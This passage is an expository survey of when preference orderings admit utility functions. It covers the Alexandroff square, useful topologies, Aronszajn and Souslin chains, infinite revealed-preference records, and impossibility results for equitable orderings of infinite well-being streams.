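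On a compact space, every continuous ordering has a best and a worst option. So on a compact path-connected space, every continuous ordering has a utility function, even if the space isn't separable. Campión and colleagues give the example of the Alexandroff square, which is the unit square with an unusual topology. A short vertical segment around a point off the diagonal is an open set. An open set around a point on the diagonal must contain a thin horizontal strip through that point, except possibly for finitely many vertical lines that don't pass through the point.

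The Alexandroff square is path-connected, because we can get from any point to any other by moving vertically to the diagonal, along it, and then vertically again. It is compact because finitely many strips cover everything except parts of finitely many vertical lines, which are themselves compact. But it isn't separable, because it contains an open segment on each of uncountably many vertical lines. So separability is necessary in metric spaces but not in general.

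Monteiro's theorem would fail if it assumed only that the space is connected. Campión and colleagues add a single point above the whole long line. The new space is connected in its order topology and has a best and a worst point, but it has no utility function because it still contains ω₁. By Monteiro's theorem, no path can lead from the rest of the space to the new point. The theorem's proof also works without paths, as long as any two points belong to some connected and separable subset.

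### Semicontinuous lexicographic orderings

Campión and colleagues showed in 2009 that if a continuous ordering on a path-connected metric space has no utility function, the reason is its length, not the reason that applies to the lexicographic plane. Any set of pairs of real numbers is countably bounded in the lexicographic ordering, because we can choose countably many first coordinates that bound all the others and then, for each of these, countably many second coordinates that bound the ones occurring with it. If a continuous ordering on such a space had a set of pairs like this as its chain, Monteiro's theorem would therefore give it a utility function.

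Every non-separable connected metric space does, however, have a semicontinuous ordering whose indifference classes are ordered like a subset of the lexicographic plane that no utility function can represent. Semicontinuity is half of continuity, since it requires only the upper contour sets, or only the lower ones, to be closed.

The construction again starts with uncountably many non-overlapping balls of the same radius ε. We label each ball with a different positive real number a. Each point's value is now a pair of numbers, which is (0, 0) for points outside the balls and points at distance ε from a centre. As we move towards the centre of the ball labelled a, the value first moves right from (0, 0) to (a, 0) and then up to (a, ε). We rank the points lexicographically by value. Because the space is connected, it has points at every distance between 0 and ε from each centre, so every value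 on these routes occurs. The routes include uncountably many vertical segments, so Debreu's argument rules out a utility function.

For any point x, the points better than x form an open set, because in each ball they are the points closer to the centre than some distance. But the points worse than x need not form an open set. Let x be the centre of the ball labelled a, with value (a, ε), and take a ball with a larger label b. On the way to (b, 0), the value passes through (a, 0), which is worse than (a, ε). Immediately afterwards the first coordinate exceeds a, so the value skips the vertical segment above (a, 0) and is better than (a, ε).

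Reversing the ranking gives an upper semicontinuous ordering, so Rader's theorem also fails on these spaces. The ranking is not the lexicographic ordering of infinite streams, which compares two streams at the first period where they differ. Campión and colleagues note that the lexicographic ordering is neither upper nor lower semicontinuous on the bounded streams with the distance described earlier.

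### Topologies on which every continuous ordering has a utility function

Gerhard Herden called a topology useful if every continuous ordering has a continuous utility function. The theorems above show that a metric space has a useful topology exactly when it is separable, but useful topologies are harder to characterize for general spaces.

A topology is useful exactly when every order topology contained in it is second countable, which follows directly from the order-topology test in the previous section. Campión and colleagues (2012) use this criterion to derive simpler sufficient conditions. For example, a path-connected space has a useful topology if it contains no uncountable collection of non-overlapping, non-empty open sets. Suppose a continuous ordering on such a space were not countably bounded above. We could then choose an option for each countable ordinal, each better than all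 the earlier ones. The options strictly between each choice and the next would form uncountably many non-overlapping, non-empty open sets, contradicting the condition. The same argument shows that the ordering is countably bounded below, so Monteiro's theorem applies. The Alexandroff square shows that the condition is not necessary.

Herden and Pallack (2000), in *Useful topologies and separable systems*, characterise useful topologies without mentioning orderings. They use nested families of open sets, since the sets of options worse than x form such a family as x varies. One of their conditions limits the number of jumps. If x ≺ y is a jump, the options worse than y form a set that is both open and closed. The condition requires a nested family of open and closed sets to be countable if each set is strictly larger than the union of the smaller ones and strictly smaller than the intersection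 of the larger ones. A second condition requires a countable collection of open sets that takes the place of an order-dense set.

Bosi and Zuanon (2020), in *Topologies for the Continuous Representability of All Continuous Total Preorders*, prove that a separable topology is useful if it meets Herden and Pallack's condition on jumps. They also claim that a useful topology is separable if it is completely regular, meaning that for any closed set and any point outside it, some continuous function is 0 at the point and 1 on the set. The second claim conflicts with Monteiro's theorem. The Alexandroff square is completely regular and has a useful topology, but it is not separable. The proof of the second claim builds an ordering by adding points one at a time but does not show that the final ordering is complete and continuous on the whole space.

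*Order Preserving Functions on Ordered Topological Vector Spaces* (Candeal, Indurain and Mehta, 1999) identifies a largest useful topology for vector spaces, where "useful" means that every continuous ordering has a continuous utility function. In a certain class of these spaces, it is the Mackey topology, a standard choice in economic models with infinitely many goods. A topology with more open sets would make more orderings continuous, including some with no continuous utility function.

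The corresponding question for upper semicontinuous orderings has a neater answer, which Bosi, Daris and Sbaiz (2024) give in *New characterizations of completely useful topologies in mathematical utility theory*. For every nested family of open sets, there must be a countable set Y of points such that, whenever one set in the family lies strictly between two others, Y contains a point that is in the larger of those two but not in the smaller. It isn't enough for every subset of the space to be separable. One of their counterexamples has that property, but the lexicographic ordering of pairs (x, i), with x real and i equal to 0 or 1, is semicontinuous on it, and no utility function represents that ordering.

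### Infinite records of choices

Separability also matters when the ordering has to be inferred from choices. Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem concerns a finite record of the bundles someone bought and the prices at the time. A utility function fits the record if each chosen bundle has at least as much utility as every bundle that cost no more. A constant function would always fit, so the theorem requires one without local maxima, meaning that every bundle has better ones arbitrarily close to it. Such a function exists exactly when the record meets this condition: if each chosen bundle in a cycle of choices cost at least as much as the next one would have at the same prices, then the two costs are equal at every step.

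De Pascale and Pegon (2026), in *The quasi-convex Rockafellar theorem*, extend the theorem to infinite records. Their bundles are points of a separable Banach space, a vector space with a notion of length in which every sequence whose members get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit. Prices may be zero or negative. The record only has to exclude cycles in which the next bundle would have been strictly cheaper at every step. The conclusion is also weaker. Some utility function makes every strictly cheaper bundle strictly worse than the chosen one, but it is only guaranteed to be upper semicontinuous, not continuous. Philip Reny had already treated infinite records in 2015, with finitely many goods and Afriat's stronger condition.

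The proof first uses the axiom of choice to construct a complete ordering from the record, then applies Rader's theorem to get a utility function. The first step also works in many non-separable spaces, but the second does not, and De Pascale and Pegon give a record for which no utility function exists.

Their example has one good for each real number. A bundle assigns an amount, possibly negative, to every good, and the sum of the squares of the amounts must be finite. Prices have the same form, and the cost of a bundle is the sum of price times amount. To see the contradiction, we need only two chosen bundles for each real number t:

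- The bundle e_t contains one unit of good t and nothing else. The person chooses it at all prices that are zero for every good up to and including t.
- The bundle v_t contains positive, quickly shrinking amounts of the goods t − 1, t − 1/2, t − 1/3 and so on. The person chooses it at all prices that are zero for every good below t.

Each bundle costs nothing at the prices where the person chooses it. Suppose that a utility function u makes strictly cheaper bundles strictly worse. The bundle e_t has a negative cost at some of the prices for v_t, namely those where good t has a negative price. So u(e_t) < u(v_t). If s < t, then v_t contains some goods between s and t. These may have negative prices when the person chooses e_s, so u(v_t) < u(e_s). Together,

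u(e_t) < u(v_t) < u(e_s) < u(v_s).

The intervals from u(e_t) to u(v_t) therefore don't overlap for different t, and there are uncountably many of them, which is impossible.

The record contains no forbidden cycle. Every step from a chosen bundle to a strictly cheaper one leads to a larger index, except the step from v_t to e_t, so no sequence of such steps can return to its start. De Pascale and Pegon's construction of an ordering applies to this space, so some complete and transitive ordering agrees with every choice in the record, although no utility function does.

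## Finding out why an ordering fails

The orderings without a utility function have mostly failed for one of two reasons. Either they contain uncountably many separate pairs of options, lined up like the real numbers, as the lexicographic plane does, or they are too long to fit inside the real numbers, as the long line is. Beardon, Candeal, Herden and colleagues (2002) proved in *The non-existence of a utility function and the structure of non-representable preference relations* that a chain, meaning an ordering without ties, has no utility function exactly when it is long, planar, Aronszajn-like or a Souslin chain. The result also covers orderings with ties, because their indifference classes form a chain.

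### Long and planar chains

A chain is long if it contains a copy of ω₁, the first uncountable ordinal, or of ω₁ in reverse. This means we can choose an option for every countable ordinal so that each is better than all the earlier ones, or so that each is worse. The long line and the ordering built from uncountably many hills are both long. A chain is short if it is not long.

A chain is planar if it contains a copy of some part of the lexicographic plane that has no utility function. By the earlier condition on split values, these are the parts with at least two points on each of uncountably many vertical lines. Taking two points from each such line gives pairs xₜ ≺ yₜ, labelled by an uncountable set of real numbers t, with yₜ ≺ xₛ whenever t < s. So a chain is planar exactly when it contains pairs labelled in this way. (If some pairs share an option, we can discard countably many of them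 and keep uncountably many that don't.)

### How to build an Aronszajn chain

An Aronszajn chain is an uncountable short chain in which no uncountable subset has a utility function. The lexicographic plane is not an Aronszajn chain, because every horizontal line in it is uncountable and has the utility function x₁.

Such chains can be constructed using only the usual axioms of set theory, including the axiom of choice, by a method that goes back to Nachman Aronszajn in 1934. The options are increasing sequences of rational numbers. Each sequence has one term for each ordinal below some countable ordinal, its length, so it can continue past its first infinitely many terms. The better of two sequences is the one with the larger number at the first place where they differ. If one sequence continues the other, the longer one is better.

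There are uncountably many increasing sequences of length ω alone, so we admit only countably many of each length. We choose them so that, given any admitted sequence p and any rational q above its least upper bound, we can extend p to an admitted sequence of any greater countable length with least upper bound q. To get from length α to α + 1, we add one more rational to the end of each admitted sequence, in every possible way. If α has no immediate predecessor, we take each admitted p shorter than α and each rational q above p's least upper bound, extend p through admitted sequences whose lengths approach α and whose least upper bounds rise to q, and admit the sequence they form together. There are only countably many choices of p and q, so we admit only countably many sequences of length α. Every countable length has at least one admitted sequence, so there are uncountably many in total.

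The proof that this is an Aronszajn chain uses one fact about the ranking. If two sequences begin with p, every sequence ranked between them also begins with p, because a sequence that doesn't is either worse than both or better than both.

Suppose some uncountable part S has a utility function, and therefore a countable order-dense set D. All the sequences in D are shorter than some countable ordinal α. Uncountably many members of S have length at least α, but there are only countably many admitted sequences of length exactly α, so two members of S begin with the same sequence p of length α. Everything ranked between them also begins with p and is therefore too long to be in D, which contradicts D being order-dense.

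The chain is also short. Suppose instead that it contains a copy S of ω₁. For each countable α, all but countably many members of S fall into countably many intervals when grouped by their first α terms. Exactly one of these intervals is uncountable, because an uncountable interval in ω₁ contains every element from some point on. Let p_α be the sequence of the first α terms shared by the members of that interval. When α is smaller than β, p_β begins with p_α, so these sequences fit together into one increasing sequence of uncountably many rationals, which is impossible. The same argument rules out a copy of ω₁ in reverse.

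Every Aronszajn chain is a lexicographically ordered tree of this general kind, as Giarlotta (2005), in *The representability number of a chain*, notes.

### Souslin chains and the axioms of set theory

A separable chain has no uncountable collection of non-overlapping, non-empty open intervals. A Souslin chain has none either, but it is not separable.

The name comes from Mikhail Suslin, whose question appeared in 1920, after his death. Suslin asked whether Cantor's description of the real line would still single it out if, instead of requiring separability, it only ruled out uncountable collections of non-overlapping intervals. The usual axioms cannot settle this. Thomas Jech and Stanley Tennenbaum independently showed in the 1960s that Souslin chains can exist consistently with the axioms, and in 1971 Robert Solovay and Tennenbaum showed that their absence is consistent too. (Both results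 assume that the axioms themselves are consistent.)

The answer affects the earlier method of proving that no utility function exists by finding uncountably many non-overlapping intervals, each containing two options that do not tie. If there are no Souslin chains, every ordering without a utility function has such a collection. To see this, suppose that an ordering has no such collection. Then it has only countably many jumps and no uncountable collection of non-overlapping, non-empty open intervals. Since its chain is not a Souslin chain, it is separable, and Fleischer's theorem gives a utility function. But if Souslin chains exist, some of them have no jumps. These chains have no utility function, but they also lack the collection that the method requires, because any interval with two members contains a non-empty open interval.

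### From four types to three

Giarlotta lists only long, planar and Aronszajn chains when stating the 2002 theorem, as do Campión and colleagues. Souslin chains need no separate entry because each contains an Aronszajn chain. We can prove this together with the harder half of the classification, which is that every short chain without a utility function is planar or contains an Aronszajn chain. By Fleischer's theorem, such a chain has uncountably many jumps or is not separable.

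Suppose the chain has uncountably many jumps, and let A be the set of their lower ends. If no uncountable subset of A has a utility function, A is an Aronszajn chain. Otherwise, some uncountable subset has one, and we can label each jump that starts in that subset with the utility of its lower end. This gives uncountably many pairs labelled by real numbers, so the chain is planar.

Now suppose the chain is not separable, so that every countable set misses some non-empty open interval. For each countable ordinal α in turn, choose a non-empty open interval I_α that contains no previously chosen option and no endpoint of an earlier interval, then choose an option z_α inside I_α. If two of these intervals overlap, the later one lies inside the earlier one, because it contains neither of the earlier one's endpoints.

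Let A be the set of chosen options. If no uncountable part of A has a utility function, A is again an Aronszajn chain. Otherwise, some uncountable part B has a utility function and a countable order-dense set D. From some ordinal on, the intervals contain no member of D. Uncountably many of these intervals have their chosen options in B. No two of them overlap, because the earlier one would then contain both chosen options and so also a member of D. In each, we pair the lower endpoint with the chosen option and label the pair with that option's utility. The chain is therefore planar.

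A Souslin chain doesn't have uncountably many non-overlapping open intervals. It is therefore short, because a copy of ω₁ would give uncountably many, such as those from λ to λ + 2 for every λ without an immediate predecessor. A Souslin chain also isn't separable, so the second construction applies. That construction can't end with uncountably many non-overlapping intervals, so A must be an Aronszajn chain.

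Taken literally, the shorter list from Campión and colleagues includes Aronszajn chains but not other chains that contain one. It therefore leaves out an Aronszajn chain with a copy of the real line placed above it. This combined chain has no utility function, but it is neither long nor planar, and it isn't an Aronszajn chain because the copy of the real line is an uncountable part with a utility function. Giarlotta's version covers this case because it only requires the chain to contain an Aronszajn chain.

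### Diagnosing an ordering

It is best to check first whether the ordering is long, because a simple test sometimes settles this. If no countable set of options bounds the ordering from above, or none bounds it from below, the ordering is long, since we can keep choosing better options, or worse ones, through all the countable ordinals. A long ordering can still have countable bounds in both directions, as we saw with the long line plus a single top point, so we have to check parts of the ordering too. An ordering is long exactly when it has either a set that contains everything worse than its members but that no countable subset bounds from above, or a set that contains everything better than its members but that no countable subset bounds from below.

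The next step is to look for a main criterion, a real-valued function f that never gives a better option a lower value than a worse one but may give both the same value. If, for uncountably many values of f, some option is strictly preferred to another with the same value, the ordering is planar, because we can take one such pair for each of those values. Conversely, every planar ordering has such a function. Given labelled pairs with bounded labels, let f(x) be the least upper bound of the labels t for which xₜ is at most as good as x, or some number below all the labels if there are none. Then xₜ and yₜ both get the value t.

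If an ordering has no utility function and is neither long nor planar, it contains an Aronszajn chain. It is worth checking a main criterion even when the ordering is long, because an ordering can have more than one problem. For example, if we place a copy of the lexicographic plane above a copy of ω₁, shortening the lower part still leaves the upper part without a utility function.

The type of failure also affects what can replace a utility function. One approach is to reduce the set of alternatives. Another is to apply several real-valued criteria in order.

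| Type | Does an uncountable part have a utility function? | Can a countable list of criteria represent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Long | Sometimes, as on the long line up to any point | Never |
| Planar | Always, for example one option from each labelled pair | Sometimes |
| Aronszajn chain | Never | Never |

Giarlotta credits the result on long chains to Fleischer and proved the result on Aronszajn chains himself. Two criteria are enough if the whole chain is a copy of part of the lexicographic plane. Such an ordering is countably bounded, so tie-breaking by a second criterion can't fully explain an ordering that isn't. But a planar ordering can need more than two criteria. Giarlotta reports that some short chains containing no Aronszajn chain need uncountably many.

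If a person ranks options by consulting a countable list of real-valued criteria in order, the ordering can't be long or contain an Aronszajn chain. If such an ordering has no utility function, it must be planar.

### Three orderings

The person in Banerjee's example wants first the largest total of two goods and then the most even split. Two criteria determine this ordering, so only the planar type is possible. At every positive total, the person still prefers some splits to others. Rounding the totals down to whole units would make a utility function possible, as it did for the wine drinker.

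De Pascale and Pegon's infinite record of choices doesn't determine a whole ordering, but it is enough to show why any ordering that agrees with it has no utility function. In any such ordering, the bundle v_t is better than e_t for every real number t, and e_s is better than v_t whenever s < t. If we label each pair (v_t, e_t) with −t, better pairs get larger labels, so the ordering is planar. Some of these orderings may also be long, because the record leaves many comparisons open.

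The third example is any ordering without ties on the collection of all sets of real numbers, which we know is too large for a utility function. We have no formula to inspect and no obvious main criterion, but the ordering must be long, because a short chain never has more members than the real line.

To prove this, we fix a rule that picks one option from every non-empty interval of a short chain, and use it to locate any option x by repeated guessing. We first apply the rule to the whole chain. If the pick is worse than x, we keep only the options better than the pick, and if it is better than x, we keep only the options worse than the pick. We then apply the rule to what is left and repeat. After infinitely many steps, we keep whatever has survived all of them and continue. The picks below x keep getting better and the picks above x keep getting worse. Since the chain is short, neither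 can continue through uncountably many steps, so the rule picks x after countably many. The sequence of "better" and "worse" answers identifies x, and there are only as many countable sequences of these answers as there are real numbers.

Bosi and colleagues use Herden and Pallack's related result about topologies. If a topology contains no uncountable well-ordered family of nested open sets, increasing or decreasing, then no family of nested open sets in it has more members than the real line.

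### Which types economists meet

Planar orderings arise whenever a continuous main criterion leaves ties for another criterion to break, as in Knoblauch's team of executives. Long orderings appear in models with infinitely many goods. On a convex set of bundles, a continuous ordering without a utility function is always long, because Monteiro's theorem implies that it isn't countably bounded. An economist who assumes continuity and convexity therefore only needs to check whether the ordering is long.

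Aronszajn chains are harder to find in economic settings. Campión and colleagues wrote in 2009 that the known general constructions of continuous or semicontinuous orderings without a utility function on metric spaces were all long. They added a planar construction and left the Aronszajn case open. Individual examples are easy to make on artificial spaces. If any two different options are at distance 1, every ordering is continuous, so we can match an uncountable set of options one-to-one with the members of an Aronszajn chain and rank them in the chain's order.

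Aronszajn chains do matter for theorems that cover every topological space. Bosi and colleagues take an Aronszajn chain with countably many jumps and give it the topology generated by the sets of options worse than each given option. The ordering is then upper semicontinuous but has no utility function. They therefore use three conditions to characterise the topologies on which every upper semicontinuous ordering has an upper semicontinuous utility function. The first excludes uncountable well-ordered families of nested open sets. The second excludes the uncountably many jumps found in the lexicographic ordering of pairs (x, 0) and (x, 1). The third excludes any Aronszajn chain of open sets between an open set and its closure, the smallest closed set containing it.

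## Checking orderings of infinite streams, many goods and information

So far we have asked whether a given ordering has a utility function. Economists often start instead from a few properties that an ordering should have, and leave the other comparisons open. Sometimes these properties alone force every ordering that has them to contain uncountably many non-overlapping intervals, each with two options that differ in rank, so none of these orderings has a utility function.

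### Equal treatment of generations

A stream of well-being is an endless sequence of numbers x = (x₁, x₂, x₃, …), where xₙ is how well off generation n is. Two requirements on a ranking of streams seem modest:

- **Strong Pareto.** If no generation is worse off in y than in x, and at least one is better off, then y is better than x.
- **Anonymity.** Swapping the entries of two generations gives an equally good stream.

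Transitivity extends anonymity to any rearrangement of finitely many entries, but not to rearrangements that move infinitely many. Anonymity comes from a long utilitarian tradition. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, cites Henry Sidgwick, who held that when people live cannot affect the value of their happiness, and Frank Ramsey, who attributed any preference for one generation over another to weakness of imagination.

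With finitely many generations, the sum of their well-being levels is a utility function that meets both requirements. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that with infinitely many generations, no ordering that meets both has a utility function. Their proof needs only two levels of well-being, 0 and 1.

List the rationals as q₁, q₂ and so on. For each real number r, let x(r) be the stream that gives generation n a 1 if qₙ < r and a 0 otherwise. Let y(r) be the same stream with its first 0 changed to a 1. By Pareto, y(r) is better than x(r).

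Now take any s greater than r. The stream x(s) has a 1 wherever x(r) does, and infinitely many further 1s, because infinitely many rationals lie between r and s. The stream y(r) has only one further 1. If x(s) also has a 1 in that place, x(s) is better than y(r) by Pareto. If not, we swap the extra 1 in y(r) with a 0 in a place where x(s) has a 1. The result is as good as y(r) by anonymity, and x(s) is better than the result by Pareto. So a utility function u would have to satisfy

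u(x(r)) < u(y(r)) < u(x(s)) whenever r < s,

which would require uncountably many non-overlapping intervals of real numbers.

The pairs x(r) and y(r) are labelled by real numbers, so these orderings are planar. They are also long, because we can choose a stream for every countable ordinal so that each is better than all the earlier ones. We choose each stream B to have infinitely many 1s where each earlier stream A has 0s, while A has only finitely many 1s where B has 0s. Finitely many swaps move those 1s of A to places where B has a 1, so B is better. We start with all 0s, and get each next stream by changing every second 0 to a 1. At an ordinal with no immediate predecessor, we take earlier streams A₁, A₂, … whose ordinals approach it, and choose places c₁ < c₂ < … such that A₁ to Aₖ all have a 0 at cₖ. The new stream has 0s at these places and 1s everywhere else, so each Aₖ has at most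 k − 1 of its 1s where the new stream has a 0.

The orderings are long, so even a countable list of real-valued criteria, applied one after another, cannot represent them. They are long even though every stream ranks between the stream of all 0s and the stream of all 1s.

### Adding continuity

Basu and Mitra did not assume continuity. Almost four decades earlier, in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, Diamond (1965) had given conditions for a continuous utility function and examined how much impatience they imply. He used two notions of closeness, the product topology and the largest difference in any one period.

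In the product topology, every continuous ordering has a utility function, but no continuous ordering can satisfy both ethical requirements, anonymity and Pareto. Anonymity makes all streams with a single 1 and otherwise 0s equally good. As the 1 moves further into the future, these streams approach the stream of all 0s, so by continuity that stream is at least as good as (1, 0, 0, …), which contradicts Pareto. An ordering that keeps continuity and Pareto must rank a benefit for the first generation above the same benefit for any sufficiently distant one.

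The topology treats differences in the far future as negligible, but Zame credits Diamond with proving that the conflict remains under the largest one-period difference, which treats all periods alike. To see why, suppose the entries can be any numbers from 0 to 1. Let x be a stream listing all the rationals from 0 to 1, and let y be x with its 0 changed to a 1. For any whole number k, we can rearrange y so that it has 1/k where x has 0, 2/k where x has 1/k, and so on up to 1 where x has (k − 1)/k. The rearranged stream is as good as y, and no entry differs from that of x by more than 1/k. As k grows, streams as good as y therefore approach x, so x is at least as good as y by continuity, but y is better by Pareto.

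Monteiro's theorem gives the same result less directly. Under Pareto, the stream of all 1s is best and the stream of all 0s is worst, so by the theorem a continuous ordering would have a utility function. Basu and Mitra's proof rules this out.

If the only levels are 0 and 1, any two different streams are at distance 1, so every ordering is continuous. The orderings still have no utility function.

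### Orderings that exist without a description

Svensson (1980), in *Equity Among Generations*, proved that some orderings meet both requirements. As Zame sketches the argument, we first call y better than x if some rearrangement of finitely many entries of y is at least as high as x everywhere and higher somewhere. This relation meets both requirements but leaves many pairs unranked, including (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …), because turning one into the other takes infinitely many swaps. Szpilrajn's theorem, whose proof uses the axiom of choice, then extends the relation to a complete one without reversing any strict ranking.

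Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, describes another construction, which compares the total well-being of the first n generations for every n. The result can differ with n, so the construction uses a free ultrafilter, which is a collection of "decisive" sets of whole numbers. No finite set is decisive, the overlap of two decisive sets is decisive, any set containing a decisive set is decisive, and for every set, either it or its complement is decisive. One stream is at least as good as another if its total is at least as large for every n in some decisive set.

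For the streams (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …), the total of the first n terms is larger by 1 for the first stream when n is odd, and the totals are equal when n is even. So the first stream is better if the odd numbers are decisive, and the two tie if the even numbers are. The two ethical requirements don't determine which set is decisive, and the axiom of choice guarantees that a free ultrafilter exists without specifying one.

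Zame showed that any ordering that meets both requirements has a defect of this kind. For the levels 0 and 1, suppose we choose two streams x and y by tossing a fair coin for each entry. If the ordering were measurable, the event that x is better than y would have a probability. Rearranging finitely many entries does not affect this event, so its probability is 0 or 1 by the Hewitt–Savage zero–one law. Since y is equally likely to be better than x, both probabilities are 0 and two random streams almost certainly tie. Some stream x* therefore almost certainly ties with a random stream y. If we switch the first entry of y from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, the new stream is just as random, so it also almost certainly ties with x*, and therefore with y. But these two streams cannot tie, because one has a 1 where the other has a 0, so the ordering is not measurable.

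In 1970 Robert Solovay constructed a model of set theory in which every set of real numbers is measurable. The model satisfies the usual axioms apart from choice, plus the axiom of dependent choice, which allows endless sequences of choices and is enough for most of classical analysis. No ordering of streams meets both requirements in this model, so we cannot prove from these weaker axioms that one exists.

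Zame also defined "explicitly described" precisely. A relation is definable if a formula of set theory picks it out, where the formula may refer to a real number and to ordinals. Zame showed that no definable relation on streams can be proved to meet both requirements, even with the full axiom of choice. A definable relation may still meet them, and one does if we add Kurt Gödel's axiom of constructibility, by which every set appears at some stage of an explicit construction.

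Zame's paper contained one false theorem, which implied that in any such ordering almost all pairs of streams tie. In *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?: Correction*, Greinecker and Nielsen constructed an ordering in which almost no pairs tie. They treated streams that are finite rearrangements of each other as one item and extended Svensson's relation to a complete ordering of these items without ties. Zame had shown that neither the set of pairs with x better than y nor the set with y better than x contains a measurable set of positive probability. He inferred that their union contains none either, but this can fail when the sets are not measurable. His other proofs use the inference only for measurable sets, where it is valid.

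Lauwers reached a similar conclusion without probability, by turning an ordering of streams into a non-Ramsey collection. A collection of infinite sets of whole numbers is Ramsey if some infinite set has all of its infinite subsets in the collection, or none of them. Non-Ramsey collections exist if we assume the axiom of choice, but Adrian Mathias showed in 1977 that Solovay's model contains none.

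An infinite set S with members n₁ < n₂ < … divides the generations from n₁ onwards into blocks, each running from one member up to just before the next. Let S₁ be the stream with 1s in the odd-numbered blocks and S₂ the stream with 1s in the even-numbered blocks. Put S in the collection if S₂ is better than S₁. We have to show that we can always remove some members of S to get an infinite set T such that exactly one of S and T is in the collection.

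- If S₂ is better, remove n₁. The even blocks become odd and the odd ones, apart from the lost first block, become even. The new S₁ is now better.
- If S₁ is better, remove n₁ and also a long run of members from n₄ onwards, which merges many blocks into one even block. The new S₂ has enough extra 1s to make up for the lost first block, so it is at least as good as the old S₁. The new S₁ has no 1s that the old S₂ lacked, so the new S₂ is better.
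- If they tie, first remove n₂, n₃, n₆, n₇ and so on, which gives infinitely many 1s to S₁ at the expense of S₂. S₁ is now better, and we continue as in the previous case.

(Lauwers's 2009 text omits the continuation in the third case, which leaves S outside the collection.)

Zame and Lauwers both rely on Solovay's model, whose construction assumes that an extra axiom about very large infinite sets is consistent. Greinecker and Nielsen mention a 2023 result by Ram Sewak Dubey and Giorgio Laguzzi, based on another kind of irregular set, for which the independence proof does not need this assumption.

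### A continuum of goods

Ruling out a utility function for streams required anonymity because there are only countably many generations. If an option has uncountably many components, a version of Pareto alone rules one out.

Suppose there is one good for every number t from 0 to 1, and a bundle specifies an amount of each. A preference is strictly monotonic if having more of any good, and no less of the others, is always better. Let xₜ be the bundle with one unit of every good below t and nothing else, and let yₜ be xₜ plus one unit of good t. Under such a preference, yₜ is better than xₜ, and if s is greater than t, xₛ is better than yₜ because it contains everything in yₜ and more. As Hervés-Beloso and Monteiro point out, a utility function would again require uncountably many non-overlapping intervals.

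They also prove that strictly monotonic preferences exist. Zermelo's theorem provides a well-ordering of the goods, and we can rank two bundles by their amounts of the first good on which they differ. If one bundle has more of some goods and no less of any, it has more of that first good, so it ranks higher.

No such preference is continuous in any topology that makes adding bundles and multiplying them by numbers continuous. If one were, then by Monteiro's theorem it would have a utility function on the bundles with between zero and one unit of each good, which the proof above rules out.

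These results depend on what counts as a bundle. With countably many goods and bounded amounts, the sum of 2⁻ⁿxₙ is a strictly monotonic utility function. Hervés-Beloso and Monteiro also allow uncountably many goods, but each bundle contains positive amounts of only countably many, and these amounts have a finite sum. That sum is then a strictly monotonic utility function. The proof also fails if bundles are integrable functions on an interval, as in many models. Two functions that differ at only one point are then the same bundle, so xₜ and yₜ are not different options.

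### More information

Dubra and Echenique (2001) proved in *Monotone Preferences over Information* that no utility function can represent a preference for more information over less if the information concerns uncountably many possible states of the world.

We can describe information as a partition, which divides the possible states into groups. The person learns which group contains the true state but nothing more. One partition is more informative than another if it splits some of the other's groups and merges none.

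Let the states be the numbers from 0 to 1. For every t below 1, let Pₜ be the partition that reveals the exact state if it is below t and otherwise reveals only that it is not. Let Qₜ also reveal whether the state is exactly t. Qₜ is more informative than Pₜ, and if s is greater than t, Pₛ is more informative than Qₜ. If a person always strictly prefers more information, a utility function for their preferences would therefore need uncountably many non-overlapping intervals, one between the utilities of Pₜ and Qₜ for each t.

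If there are only countably many states, some preferences of this kind do have utility functions. We can list all pairs of different states and define a partition's utility as the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over every n for which it separates the n-th pair. A more informative partition separates all the pairs that a less informative one does, plus at least one more, so its utility is higher.

The theorem does not apply to someone for whom more information is never worse but not always strictly better. Suppose, for example, that a person wants information only to make better decisions and regards all numbers from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Learning whether the state is exactly t is worthless to this person, because that event has probability zero. The expected benefit from using the information is a utility function for this person, and it gives Pₜ and Qₜ the same value.

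### Giving up anonymity

The most common way to get a utility function for infinite streams is to discount later entries. If δ is between 0 and 1 and the entries are bounded, the sum of δⁿxₙ is a utility function that satisfies strong Pareto. But with δ = 0.9, a gain for generation 51 gets only about 0.5% of the weight of the same gain for generation 1.

Weaker forms of equal treatment avoid some consequences of this. Chichilnisky (2013), in *Sustainable Development*, requires that neither the present nor the future be a dictator over society's choices, and characterises the preferences that satisfy this. *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions* uses Hammond equity for the future, a condition that Lauwers also discusses. It favours a sacrifice by the present generation that benefits all later ones equally, provided the present generation remains better off than they are. For example,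 it favours (8, 2, 2, …) over (10, 1, 1, …), whereas a discounter with δ = 0.5 chooses the second stream.

### Weakening Pareto

We can also keep anonymity and require an improvement only when enough generations gain and none loses. Even if infinitely many must gain, no utility function can represent the ordering. In Basu and Mitra's proof, we can form y(r) by changing 0s to 1s for an infinite sequence of rationals that decrease towards r. All but finitely many of these rationals lie below s, and finitely many swaps handle the others, so the proof still produces its intervals. *On the impossibility of representing infinite utility streams* (Crespo, Nuñez and Rincón–Zapatero, 2009) proves an impossibility theorem for a condition of this type, which can ignore gains to finitely many generations.

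Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2020), in *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders*, weaken Pareto further to upper asymptotic Pareto, which applies only if the share of gainers among the first n generations does not tend to zero as n grows. They still find that no utility function can represent such an ordering, and that the existence of such an ordering implies that a non-Ramsey set exists. The previous argument extends to this case if we replace the n-th generation with a block of generations n times as numerous as all the earlier ones together. Any infinite collection of blocks then contains a large share of the generations up to the end of each of its blocks.

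A utility function is possible if there are only two levels and a stream has to rank higher only when almost every generation gains. *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020) studies the case where the share of gainers tends to one, and *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026) the case where all but finitely many generations gain. With levels 0 and 1, the lower limit of the average over the first n generations satisfies both conditions. Under weak Pareto, a stream has to rank higher only when every generation gains, and Lauwers notes that the lowest entry is then a utility function even if the levels are 0, ε, 2ε and so on without end.

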